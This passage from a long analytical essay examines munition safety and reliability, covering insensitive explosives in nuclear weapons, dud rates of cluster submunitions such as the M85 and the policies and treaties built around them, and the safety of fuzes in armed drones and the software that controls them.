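The sceptics have a stronger case than the Army had in the 1950s. Engineers can test a new switch thousands of times and calculate how much it reduces reliability, but they can't do that for an altered nuclear part. A change might reduce confidence in the part without affecting its reliability, because the old tests used a slightly different design. The Pentagon must also consider that confidence, because a deterrent depends on what other countries believe about it.

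The benefit is also hard to demonstrate if the weapons already meet Walske's limits. Suppose ten weapons have accidents over the next century. If each accident has a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the total chance is one in 100,000, and a tenfold improvement would lower it to one in a million. The stronger argument for insensitive explosive is that it makes an accident less likely to scatter plutonium. Accidents have done so several times, and Walske set no limit on that risk.

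Several participants therefore preferred to start outside the nuclear part, for example with better vehicles for transporting warheads. Such changes could take months or years instead of decades and would raise no doubts about whether the weapon works. The government has also been cautious about changing warheads. The Navy refused to switch to insensitive explosive when it refurbished the W76, its most numerous warhead, because it believed its weapons faced fewer dangers than the Air Force's bombs. For the new B61-12 bomb, the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the stockpile for the Departments of Defense and Energy, turned down a design meant to prevent a nuclear explosion even if the conventional explosive went off at several points at once.

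## When a dud is itself a danger: submunitions, mines and unexploded shells

A nuclear weapon that has been through a fire should end up as a dud, because nobody wants it to explode any more and specialists will come to collect it. But a submunition that fails to explode in a field may lie there armed until a plough hits it or a child picks it up. This is a functional failure for the army that fired it and a safety failure for the people who live there, because the munition can now explode when nobody wants it to. The numerical limits in MIL-STD-1316 do not cover this danger, since they apply only until safe separation.

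The chance that a munition later hurts someone is a product of three terms:

P(harm) = P(dud) × P(someone disturbs it, given a dud) × P(it explodes and hurts someone, given that someone disturbs it)

A functional requirement limits only the first term. Clearance teams and public warnings reduce the second, and fuze design affects the third.

### What 10,000 submunitions leave behind

Laos gives a rough idea of how often duds hurt people. *Cluster Munitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) cites Red Cross estimates that American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s left 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions there, which have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties. That is about one casualty for every 900 to 2,700 duds. The table applies this ratio to three dud rates.

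| Dud rate | Duds if the army fires 10,000 | Duds if it fires until 10,000 explode | Later casualties per million fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 101 | 4–11 |
| 5% | 500 | 526 | 19–56 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 1,765 | 56–167 |

The casualty figures are crude, because they depend on how many people live nearby and how soon the land is cleared. Still, even the lowest figure is above the fuze standard's limit of one in a million for arming before launch. That limit also covers every fuze that arms, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If all the duds were armed, a dud rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 armed duds per million munitions.

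An artillery battery can make up for duds by firing more shells, but the extra rounds leave more duds. The army also has little reason of its own to pay for a better submunition, because raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent gives it only 4 percent more explosions. The same improvement leaves 80 percent fewer duds for the people who return to the land.

Ordinary shells also leave duds, but far fewer than cluster shells do. The US Army measured a dud rate of 2.75 percent for its 155 mm shells, so 100 of them would leave about three duds. An older American cluster shell of the same calibre holds 88 submunitions. Human Rights Watch reports that tests of such submunitions found dud rates of 14 to 23 percent, so 100 cluster shells would leave at least 1,200 duds.

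### Exploding late and going inert

Designers have two ways to deal with a munition that did not explode on time. Self-destruction makes it explode by itself after a delay. Self-deactivation makes it lose something it needs to explode, such as battery power.

| | Self-destruction | Self-deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to explode on time | No change | No change, unless it acts too soon |
| Munitions left on the ground | Fewer | Same number |
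| Chance that one left behind explodes when disturbed | Little change | Lower |
| New way to go wrong | It explodes near people who arrive before the delay ends, or after an accidental release | It goes inert before it should have worked |

Self-destruction therefore turns some false negatives into late explosions, which can be false positives if the army's own troops have reached the target by then. The US Navy's safety board had raised a similar objection about accidental releases aboard ship. Self-deactivation carries no such risk, but it leaves a case full of explosive that looks the same as a live munition.

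Self-destruction and self-deactivation do not necessarily help with a munition that never armed. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 submunitions fail to explode on time, 200 of them armed and 300 unarmed. If self-destruction works in 80 percent of the armed ones, 40 armed duds remain. If self-deactivation then works in 90 percent of those, four remain armed and live. The manufacturer could report a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.04 percent, even though the clearance team would have to deal with 340 unexploded submunitions, a dud rate of 3.4 percent.

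*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) rejected the hazardous dud rate as misleading. In sensitivity tests, forces comparable to rough handling or transport could arm an unarmed dud and then detonate it. An unarmed dud may be safer than an armed one, but whoever finds one can't count on it staying unarmed.

### The M85 in tests and in combat

The M85 is an Israeli submunition that weighs about 300 grams and has a self-destruct mechanism. A 155 mm shell carries 49 of them. When governments began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, some wanted to exempt submunitions that had such a mechanism or failed less than 1 percent of the time. The M85 was their best example. King (a former British bomb disposal officer), Dullum (a Norwegian defence scientist) and Østern (of the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid) compared its record in tests with its record in war.

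| Source of the figure | Evidence | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|
| British commanders, Iraq, 2003 | Planning assumption | 0.74% |
| Norwegian test, 2006 | 104 duds among 9,408 | 1.11% |
| Combat in Iraq, 2003 | A bomb disposal specialist recalled 2 to 4 duds per shell | 4–8% |
| Combat in Lebanon, 2006 | Surveys of three sites | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

British guns fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq. The assumed dud rate implies about 760 duds, while the rate the specialist recalled implies 4,000 to 8,000.

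Even the very large Norwegian test could not show whether the M85 met a 1 percent limit on duds. If the submunitions failed independently, the 95 percent interval for the dud rate runs from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. The rate also depended on how the testers fired the shells. It was 1.47 percent with the strongest propellant charge that Norway's guns could use, and British and Israeli guns, which have longer barrels, can use a stronger charge.

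Self-destruction contributed little. It caused only 26 of the 9,304 explosions and failed in nine armed duds, so it worked in 26 of 35 cases. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.38 percent. The other 95 duds had not armed properly, and the M85's self-destruction works only after arming, so even a perfect version would have left a dud rate of 1.01 percent. The test range was flat, hard gravel, on which the main fuze usually worked, so self-destruction was rarely needed. It would have been needed far more often in mud or thick vegetation.

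King and colleagues acknowledged that they could survey only reported sites in Lebanon, which biases the figures upward because nobody reports a site without duds. But this alone can't explain such a large gap. If the true dud rate were 1 percent and each site had received one shell, about 61 percent of sites would have had no duds, and the rest would have averaged 2.6 percent, well short of 10. The dud rate could still have varied from place to place, and another clearance group provisionally estimated 1.5 to 3 percent at a different site. I would trust the figure of about 10 percent for the three sites, but not as an average for the whole war.

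In other respects the survey was generous to the M85. It left out shells that had not opened properly, including three at one site that accounted for 43 duds. Leaving them out is right for judging the submunition's own reliability, but the farmer still has to avoid those 43 duds. The ground was also mostly hard, and the gun crews were professional soldiers who were not under fire.

### The case for low-dud designs

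The M85 did better than the older American submunitions in Lebanon. Its dud rate was around 10 percent, while the UN-backed clearance centre there considered 25 percent realistic for all types combined. This supports the case for self-destruction, but the M85 was also newer and better made, so self-destruction may explain only part of the difference.

Their best argument is that designers can improve on the M85. *Cluster Munition Replacement Technologies (CMRT) S&T Concepts*, a briefing from ARDEC, the US Army's armaments research centre, attributes the failure of earlier American attempts to self-destruct mechanisms that depended on the same steps as the main fuze. A backup that works independently should do better. If the main fuze and the backup each fail 10 percent of the time, only 1 percent of submunitions remain as duds. But as with Kunstmann's pair of fuzes, the figure rises to 1.8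 percent if a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as two submunitions colliding in the air.

Lithuania made a similar argument in 2024 when it gave notice that it would leave the treaty banning cluster munitions, citing "significant advancements" in the technology, including better self-destruction. Norwegian People's Aid responded by reissuing the M85 study. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) states that no submunition on the market or in development changes the findings, and that none can reach a 1 percent dud rate in combat. The second claim goes further than the evidence, since a study of one design can't rule out every future one. But anyone who claims to have a better design should have to show results from mud, snow and forest, not only from a gravel range.

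Another defence of cluster munitions is that all weapons leave duds. Norwegian People's Aid replied by comparing two versions of an American missile, assuming a dud rate of 10 percent for both. An attack with 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, and one with 500 missiles that each carry 950 submunitions would leave 47,500. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one cluster missile may replace several single-warhead missiles. But it would have to replace 950 of them to leave no more duds than they would, or 95 if its submunitions failed only 1 percent of the time.

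US officials have also argued that armies without cluster munitions would fire massed artillery and rocket barrages instead, and cause more destruction around the target. That could be true for some targets, but the argument concerns harm during the attack, so a low dud rate has no bearing on it. A promised low dud rate can even increase that harm. Human Rights Watch thought that such a promise had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 with less care.

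### From 99 percent to "advanced features"

In a January 2001 memorandum, US Defense Secretary William Cohen set a goal that future submunitions function at least 99 percent of the time. The policy covered only submunitions that entered full production from fiscal year 2005 onwards, and the Pentagon could grant waivers. The policy did not apply to the existing stockpile, which held about 728 million submunitions in 2004. Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by an international campaign coalition, describes how the policy later changed.

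In June 2008, Robert Gates, a later Defense Secretary, limited the use of cluster munitions as well as their purchase. After 2018, US forces could use them only if no more than 1 percent of the submunitions remained unexploded in their intended environments, and he allowed no waivers. Gates also used a different measure from Cohen's. A submunition that self-destructs too late has not functioned as intended, but it leaves no dud, so it could count as a failure under Cohen's 2001 goal and a success under the 2008 limit.

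Gates's wording had a gap, because it referred to unexploded submunitions "after arming". If only armed duds count, the M85's dud rate in Norway falls from 1.11 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the M85 passes easily. Congress also used "after arming" in a law restricting exports of cluster munitions.

According to the Pentagon, the air-dropped CBU-105, whose submunitions search for vehicles, was the only weapon in its stockpile that met the limit. The policy would have required the armed forces to give up more than 99.9 percent of their cluster munitions. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the policy on 30 November 2017, a year before the deadline. Senior commanders may now approve the use of older types until enough replacements arrive, but he set no deadline for the replacements. Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* quotes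 the Pentagon's argument that giving up the stockpile would have risked "much greater military and civilian casualties".

New purchases must meet at least one of three conditions. The first is that no more than 1 percent of the submunitions fail to detonate once properly released. The second is that the Convention on Cluster Munitions did not prohibit the weapon as of the policy's date. The third is that each submunition has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and its own power source, without which it cannot arm or detonate. Under this third condition, a submunition that arms but does not explode must also become permanently inoperable within 15 minutes, and ordinary handling must not be able to arm or detonate one that never armed.

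The last requirement addresses the objection that unarmed duds are dangerous too. But submunitions with the advanced features don't have to meet a maximum dud rate. A submunition with a 5 percent dud rate could qualify if all the duds were inert, and anyone who found one would be unable to tell from the outside that it was inert.

The policy requires these features in "each" submunition. Testing a sample cannot prove that every submunition meets this requirement, so reviewers need criteria they can apply. JOTP-055, a joint US test procedure dated 26 January 2023, sets criteria for the advanced features. Ostar-Exel and Picinic listed it in August 2026 among the documents that the services' safety boards use for independent reviews. The people who judge fuze safety, as well as those who measure reliability, therefore now consider what happens to a dud after the attack.

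The United States has since begun buying cluster munitions again. On 30 September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli government, for a 155 mm shell called the XM1208, according to Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. In December the Army looked for American companies that could make 30,000 a year. Each shell holds nine submunitions. At a dud rate of 1 percent, firing 30,000 of them would leave 2,700 duds, while firing 30,000 older shells with 88 submunitions each would leave 26,400. Most of the reduction in duds could therefore come from carrying fewer submunitions, whatever their dud rate turns out to be.

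American statements have not matched the purchases. On 17 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the Middle East, condemned Iran's cluster munitions as an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) points out that US policy treats cluster munitions as legitimate. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

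### A failure rate or a list of features

Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Unlike a submunition, a mine is meant to lie in wait and later become harmless, so the limits depend on time. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

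Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 remain, self-deactivation may fail in no more than one in 100 of them. This failure rate is conditional on self-destruction having failed, so it includes every fault that disables both features. If 5 percent of those 1,000 mines also failed to deactivate, 50 would still work, five times the limit. Even when a mine type meets both limits, 990 inert mines may remain on the ground, and a clearance team has to treat every one as live.

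To show with 90 percent confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after four months, a tester would have to leave about 2,300 mines for that long and find that none still worked. The protocol has no inspectors to run such a test, so other countries have to rely largely on the owner's word. Many governments later decided that numerical limits were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The United States did not join that treaty, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened U.S. restrictions on using such mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026).

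The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 contains no failure rate. It bans cluster munitions in general but exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions, which ARDEC summarised for the Army's designers:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation.

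The M85 shows why a limit on failure rates would have been hard to enforce. Its dud rate could be above or below 1 percent, depending on the charge, the ground and whether unarmed duds counted. Owners could also choose which tests to average. Britain combined a result of 2.3 percent from a trial in Norway with 0.74 percent from factory acceptance tests and reported 1.9 percent. Few governments publish their test data, and the most advanced submunitions are too expensive to fire by the thousand. Number and weight are easier to check, because an inspector can count the submunitions in a shell and weigh one.

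The limit on numbers also caps how many duds each weapon can leave, which a limit on the failure rate alone does not. A rocket with 644 submunitions leaves more than six duds on average at a failure rate of 1 percent, while a shell with nine leaves fewer than one even at 10 percent. The requirement to engage a single target addresses the harm done by submunitions that do explode, which a failure rate does not measure.

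The Pentagon said that the CBU-105 met the 1 percent limit, but the US inventory lists it with ten submunitions, one more than the treaty allows. Saudi-led forces used it in Yemen, and in at least three attacks Human Rights Watch found submunitions that had not been released or had not exploded. This casts doubt on the 1 percent figure in combat. It also shows that requiring certain features is not enough, because an electronic self-destruct mechanism can meet the treaty's requirement and still fail in the field. A stricter rule would require both the features and evidence that they work.

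Countries that wanted to regulate cluster munitions by failure rate tried again with a draft protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would have exempted cluster munitions with a manufacturer-stated failure rate of 1 percent and banned those made before 1980. The United States supported it, but the negotiations collapsed in 2011.

### Attacks, remnants and Lithuania's withdrawal

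Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and remnants caused 117 (Mines Action Canada, 2026). Civilians made up 87 percent of the total, and at least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. The total is the second highest since the Monitor began counting, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026), and more than three times the 314 recorded for 2024.

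Attacks caused 946 casualties, 89 percent of the total, and lower dud rates could not have prevented them. Those casualties depended on the choice of target and the area the weapon covered. But a single year's count understates the harm from duds, which can keep killing people long after an attack. People in Laos are still dying from submunitions dropped more than fifty years ago, and the duds now accumulating in Ukraine will probably cause casualties for decades.

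Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention took effect on 6 March 2025. No country had left before, and 47 countries formally condemned the decision, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* (2025). The convention still has 112 member states because Vanuatu joined six months later. Lithuania cited the threat from Russia, so it would most likely use cluster munitions to defend its own territory. Its soldiers and farmers would then live with the duds, which gives the government a strong reason to test any submunition in Lithuanian forest and snow before buying it.

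## Armed drones, remote control and software

The limits in MIL-STD-1316 loosen in steps after launch and end at safe separation, because by then a shell is on its way to the enemy and will not come back. An armed drone takes off much more gently than a shell leaves a gun, may circle for a long time while its operator looks for a target, and may return with the charge still aboard. If it turns back, it crosses the safe separation distance again, toward the launch site, possibly with an armed fuze.

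### Telling a take-off from a bump

Most fuzes in the First World War relied on a single safety mechanism. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical signs of launch, as DEVCOM Armaments Center notes. A gun produces both every time it fires, but a small drone may accelerate no harder at takeoff than when a soldier lifts it out of a truck.

In the earlier bell-curve model, a separation of 4.65 standard deviations between launches and rough handling held each kind of error to 1 percent. Suppose a drone's take-off differs from rough handling by only 2 standard deviations. With the threshold halfway between the averages, each safety feature makes each kind of error 16 percent of the time. Three features in series would let the fuze arm on only 60 percent of real flights, and would wrongly let it arm in four of every thousand cases of rough handling. Even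 if each fuze were handled roughly only once, that rate would be 4,000 times the limit of one in a million.

A command from the operator can fill the gap. It shows much more clearly than a gentle movement that someone wants the fuze to arm, and nuclear designers added a human signal for a similar reason. But operators make mistakes. If they send the arming command too early once in a thousand flights, the other safeguards have to stop all but one in a thousand of those errors to keep the overall rate at one in a million flights.

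Designers of remotely controlled drones must also decide what the fuze should do when the radio link fails. If it returns to a safe state, an enemy can make the drone a dud by jamming the link near the target. Suppose drones with this fuze work 95 percent of the time when the link is intact, but one in five loses the link during the attack. Functional reliability then falls to 76 percent. If the fuze instead stays armed and the drone can finish the attack alone, reliability remains 95 percent, but a drone that loses its link and comes down in the wrong place is still armed, and nobody can switch it off.

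### From storage to attack and back

The table covers a drone that may return from its mission. The last column gives the limits in paragraph 4.3 of MIL-STD-1316E, which does not include a return phase.

| Stage | Who is near the charge | Failure to limit | Limit in paragraph 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, transport, fitting the charge | Handlers and operators | Arming or functioning | 1 in 1,000,000 |
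| Take-off to safe separation | Operators | Arming or functioning too soon | 1 in 1,000,000 until the arming sequence starts; then 1 in 1,000 for arming |
| Flight and loitering | Whoever is below | Functioning away from the target | None, unless friendly forces still need protection |
| Attack | The target | Dud | None; the drone's own specification applies |
| Recall | Nobody yet | Fuze fails to return to a safe state | None stated |
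| Return, landing and unloading | Operators and handlers | Fuze arrives armed, arms again or functions | None stated |
| Storage until the next flight | Handlers | Arming or functioning | None stated for a fuze that has already armed once |

The standard arguably covers the drone's return already, since its limits apply until friendly forces "no longer need protection", and they need it again when the drone comes back. Paragraph 4.3 doesn't specify which of its limits would then apply, but one in a million is the natural choice for a drone that people are about to pick up.

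The chance that a drone lands with an armed fuze is roughly

P(armed on landing) = P(it armed in flight) × P(it fails to return to safe, given that it armed)

If half of all returning drones had armed, the return to safe could fail only twice in a million times to meet that limit. If operators armed drones only when sure of a target, so that one returning drone in a hundred had armed, the return to safe could fail once in 10,000 times. Arming late therefore makes that limit much easier to meet. It also keeps take-off under the strict limit of one in a million, because the looser limit applies only once the arming sequence has begun. However, it gives the fuze less time to arm before an attack, and some drones may reach a target too soon and fail to explode.

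For a reusable drone, the limit on the risk of arming too early also has to be defined either for each flight or for the fuze's whole life. Keeping that risk to one in a thousand over 50 flights would require a limit of about one in 50,000 for each flight.

Crashes also need to be treated differently from accidents such as dropping a shell, because small drones hit trees and wires often enough that a crash near the operator is arguably part of normal use. If 1 in 20 take-offs ended in a crash and the charge stayed dangerous in 1 in 1,000 crashes, 1 in 20,000 flights would leave a live munition near its own crew.

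### An accident in Gaza

On 24 September 2026 an Israeli armed drone crashed onto a canopy inside an outpost in Gaza after apparently striking something, perhaps a cable or a pole, on takeoff. Its two operators, both certified and experienced, switched off the remote control, which should have prevented the charge from exploding, according to Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026). They then carried the drone out of the outpost to protect the other soldiers, and nobody called a bomb disposal team. It exploded on the way and killed them both.

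Three days later the Israeli military was still trying to find out why. Ben Kimon (2026), in *2 IDF reservists killed after drone malfunctions, explodes in Gaza*, reported that the military had suspended use of the model and was looking into possible communications interference. The Jewish Chronicle's *Two IDF reservists killed in Gaza after drone they were operating exploded* (2026) described a wider grounding that covered attack drones and drones that drop munitions. By 27 September the military increasingly believed that Hamas was not involved. That would not rule out interference, since friendly radios can also disturb a link.

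The early and later accounts differ on whether the men were already carrying the drone when it exploded, which matters to investigators. In Ben Kimon's early account, it exploded as the men approached it, and The Jerusalem Post's *Two IDF soldiers killed after Israeli drone explodes inside Gaza Strip outpost* quoted their division commander saying much the same. If it exploded before anyone touched it, movement was probably not the trigger. Israel National News later reported that the men were carrying it, in which case the movement could have set off a fuze that had armed or that the crash had damaged.

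Whatever the cause, the operators could not tell whether the fuze had become safe after they switched off the remote control. Suppose the return to safe fails in one crash out of a hundred. An independent indicator that wrongly showed "safe" for one live fuze in a thousand would reduce the chance of an undetected live fuze to one in 100,000 crashes. But if the same impact could damage both the fuze and its indicator, the indicator might only encourage people to pick up a live drone. A rule that crews must leave every crashed drone to specialists avoids this problem, but it is hard to follow in a small outpost, where leaving the drone alone also puts people at risk.

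One accident does not establish a failure rate, because the number of flights is unknown. Israel National News reports that 82 of the 474 soldiers who had died in Gaza were killed in operational accidents, but those 82 deaths come from accidents of every kind.

An enemy's drone presents a different danger, much like that of any other dud, because the people clearing it have no remote control for it and may not know how its fuze works. In July 2026 a US soldier, Sergeant Michael Swinton, died during the controlled detonation of ordnance from a downed Iranian attack drone (Wentling, 2026, *Pentagon identifies soldier killed in controlled detonation of Iranian drone*).

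### JOTP-057 and STANAG 4809

Before 2017, US standards writers were already working on requirements for networked munitions that an operator could switch on, off and on again wirelessly. JOTP-057, a new joint US procedure, offers guidance on "safe and recoverable remotely controlled fuzing systems" for lethal drones. In August 2026, Ostar-Exel and Picinic listed it among their board's recent accomplishments but gave no publication date.

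JOTP-057 does not appear to replace the older standards. Ostar-Exel and Picinic presented it beside MIL-STD-1316 and MIL-STD-1911, the standard for munitions placed by hand, and distinguished mandatory fuze safety requirements from drone guidance that is optional, depending on whether it applies. Combining the standards makes sense because an operator who switches on an armed drone stands next to the charge, like someone placing a demolition charge, and a few minutes later the drone is a munition in flight. Their briefing gives no failure rate for the drone's return, so it does not show what belongs in the empty cells of the timeline.

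NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4809. The same briefing lists it as new, with "Ratification in Sept 2026", which could mean that ratification was to begin or finish then. During ratification, member states declare whether they will adopt a text, and NATO promulgates the agreement afterwards. A buyer should therefore confirm that STANAG 4809 is in force before relying on it in a contract.

Troops also want charges they can move from one type of drone to another. A fuze that detects the take-off of one drone may not detect that of a heavier one, and it may register the ordinary vibration of a third as a take-off. The US board was still discussing how to meet this demand.

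### Thirty days to answer

The Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (10 July 2025) orders weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones, those weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Because the order does not require approval, a board can still refuse or ask for more evidence. The memorandum, which states that "our major risk is risk-avoidance," also lets colonels buy and test small drones, including ones their own troops build, and aims to give every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026.

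The Defense Innovation Board's *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapon Systems* argued for faster certification and production in January 2025, after interviews with more than 150 officials, soldiers and company founders. The board, which advises the Pentagon, feared that US troops would enter a war with too few drones and be killed by the enemy's. It wanted to replace each service's separate weapons certification with a joint one and to halve the time needed to reach initial production, with senior leaders briefed on the risks. It also found that safety rules kept one Army company from flying several drones at once or training with expendable ones. Such restrictions can also make drones less safe to use, since crews who rarely practise will probably make more mistakes in combat.

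Whether waiting for a safer fuze saves lives depends partly on how often the existing one kills operators and how long it would be in use. In an invented example, an army flies 10,000 armed drones a month, every 5,000 flights save one soldier's life, and a hastily approved fuze kills one operator per 50,000 flights. If the army waits two months for a fuze that causes no accidents, it loses four soldiers whom the drones would have saved. The hasty fuze would kill an average of 0.2 operators a month, so waiting saves lives overall only if the army would use that fuze for more than 20 months. Many drones will be obsolete before then. If the hasty fuze instead kills one operator per 10,000 flights, the threshold falls to four months.

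This calculation requires knowing how much safer the extra review makes the fuze, and a new design has almost no record to go on. The comparison also assumes that the review causes the delay. In March 2026 Ben Harris, director of the National Armaments Consortium, an association of over 1,200 companies, universities and other organisations, estimated that adapting an already vetted system could take 12 months, according to DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production*. A completely new fuze would be more complicated. If a review took 90 days of those 12 months, cutting it to 30 would save only two months. Programmes with weak evidence may save no time, because the board can still reject them at the end of the 30 days.

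Harris's consortium is trying to save time by standardising drone fuzes instead. Harris compared the goal to the Picatinny rail, the common mount that lets soldiers attach many kinds of sight or lamp to a rifle. With ten types of drone and ten types of charge, a safety board might have to examine 100 pairings. If all of them used one common connection with well-defined limits, the board might need only 20 reviews, one for each drone and each charge. Harris expected the government to focus "jealously" on safety and manufacturers to object to whatever slowed production, but he thought both would settle on a few designs that were safe and easy to make.

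Standardisation has a drawback, which the Gaza accident illustrates. After an unexplained explosion, an army that uses ten different fuzes can ground only the drones that carry the fuze involved. If every drone has the same fuze, the army has to ground them all or accept the risk. So although a common fuze is meant to reduce the number of reviews, it should be reviewed more thoroughly than any of the ten would have needed to be.

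It has also become less clear who makes the final decision. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), issued on 29 June, puts one manager in charge of most military drones. That manager will "review, revise, and establish safety certification standards", determine when drones are ready for mass production, and be able to halt the fielding of any system. The memorandum does not mention the weapons boards, although Barth reports that the Army's fuze board has authority over unmanned munitions. It also tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". An office with that instruction may still set strict standards, but it would be safer to leave decisions about individual fuzes to people who are not judged on delivery dates.

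### Software that counts as certain to fail

A drone's fuze may depend on software to interpret its sensors and the operator's commands. The Army's fuze board has analysts assign software and microprocessor logic a failure probability close to 100 percent, according to Stephen Redington's briefing for DEVCOM Armaments Center. This figure is an assumption for the fault tree, not a prediction of how often the software will fail in flight.

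The table shows its effect on a hypothetical fuze that arms by mistake only if the software and every hardware lock wrongly allow it. Each hardware lock opens wrongly one time in a thousand, independently of the others.

| What prevents arming | Result if software fails once in 1,000 times | Result if software is certain to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,000 in a million | Certain to arm |
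| Software and one hardware lock | 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Software and two hardware locks | 0.001 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Software and two hardware locks, one of which the software can open | 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

Only the third design meets a limit of one in a million under the Army's assumption. The fourth has the same number of parts, but a software fault defeats two of its three safeguards at once. The rule therefore makes designers keep enough protection outside the software's control, and it reveals when a seemingly independent safeguard depends on the software.

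There are good reasons to be so strict. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, and each mistake takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. The program's failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise in service, which nobody can know in advance. Butler and Finelli had also shown that testing can't establish that the rate is low enough for such uses. Under this assumption, however, a team that writes excellent software gets no credit for it in the safety calculation and has to add hardware. The extra hardware makes the drone heavier, and each added lock can cause duds.

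The reliability analysis requires the program's actual probability of working. An analyst who instead used the fault tree's figure of 100 percent would conclude that the munition never works.

Giving software no safety credit may also be the best way to reconcile the fuze boards' reviews with the Pentagon's demand for speed. The July 2025 memorandum calls for drone software to be updated within hours, while the Army's board reviews every modification that affects fuze safety. An update can't weaken a safety argument that assumes the software fails, provided that the new code can't affect the hardware locks. Someone has to verify that condition, and a bad update could still turn a whole fleet into duds. The return flight is a harder case because, if the fuze depends on software to become safe again, the safety argument has to assume that it stays armed. Either hardware has to make it safe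 or the crew has to treat every returning drone as live.

NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) describes its aim as "a reasonable level of assurance" that software in munitions will behave with acceptable risk, but attaches no number to that aim. Two reviewers could easily disagree about what is reasonable, whereas the Army's rule gives them the same starting figure.

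Standards bodies have so far published little on machine learning. Ostar-Exel and Picinic named it among the technologies that affect US fuze standards, along with hypersonic weapons, new logic devices and unmanned munitions, but gave no rule for it. Barth reports that some current fuzes use artificial intelligence to detect targets.

### A working fuze and the wrong target

If a drone mistakes an ambulance for a military truck and explodes on hitting it, the fuze has worked as designed. A one-in-a-million limit on early arming does not prevent this, because the error lies in the choice of target. The Pentagon addresses such errors in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which it revised in January 2023. The directive calls the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack an "unintended engagement". It requires designs that allow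 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, and, for certain autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It sets no maximum failure rate. The Department of War memorandum of June 2026 gives the new drone manager a part in any revision of autonomy policy, so one office may come to shape the rules for both kinds of error. The two still need separate evidence, because tests of how well a drone chooses targets do not show whether it could explode in its operator's hands.
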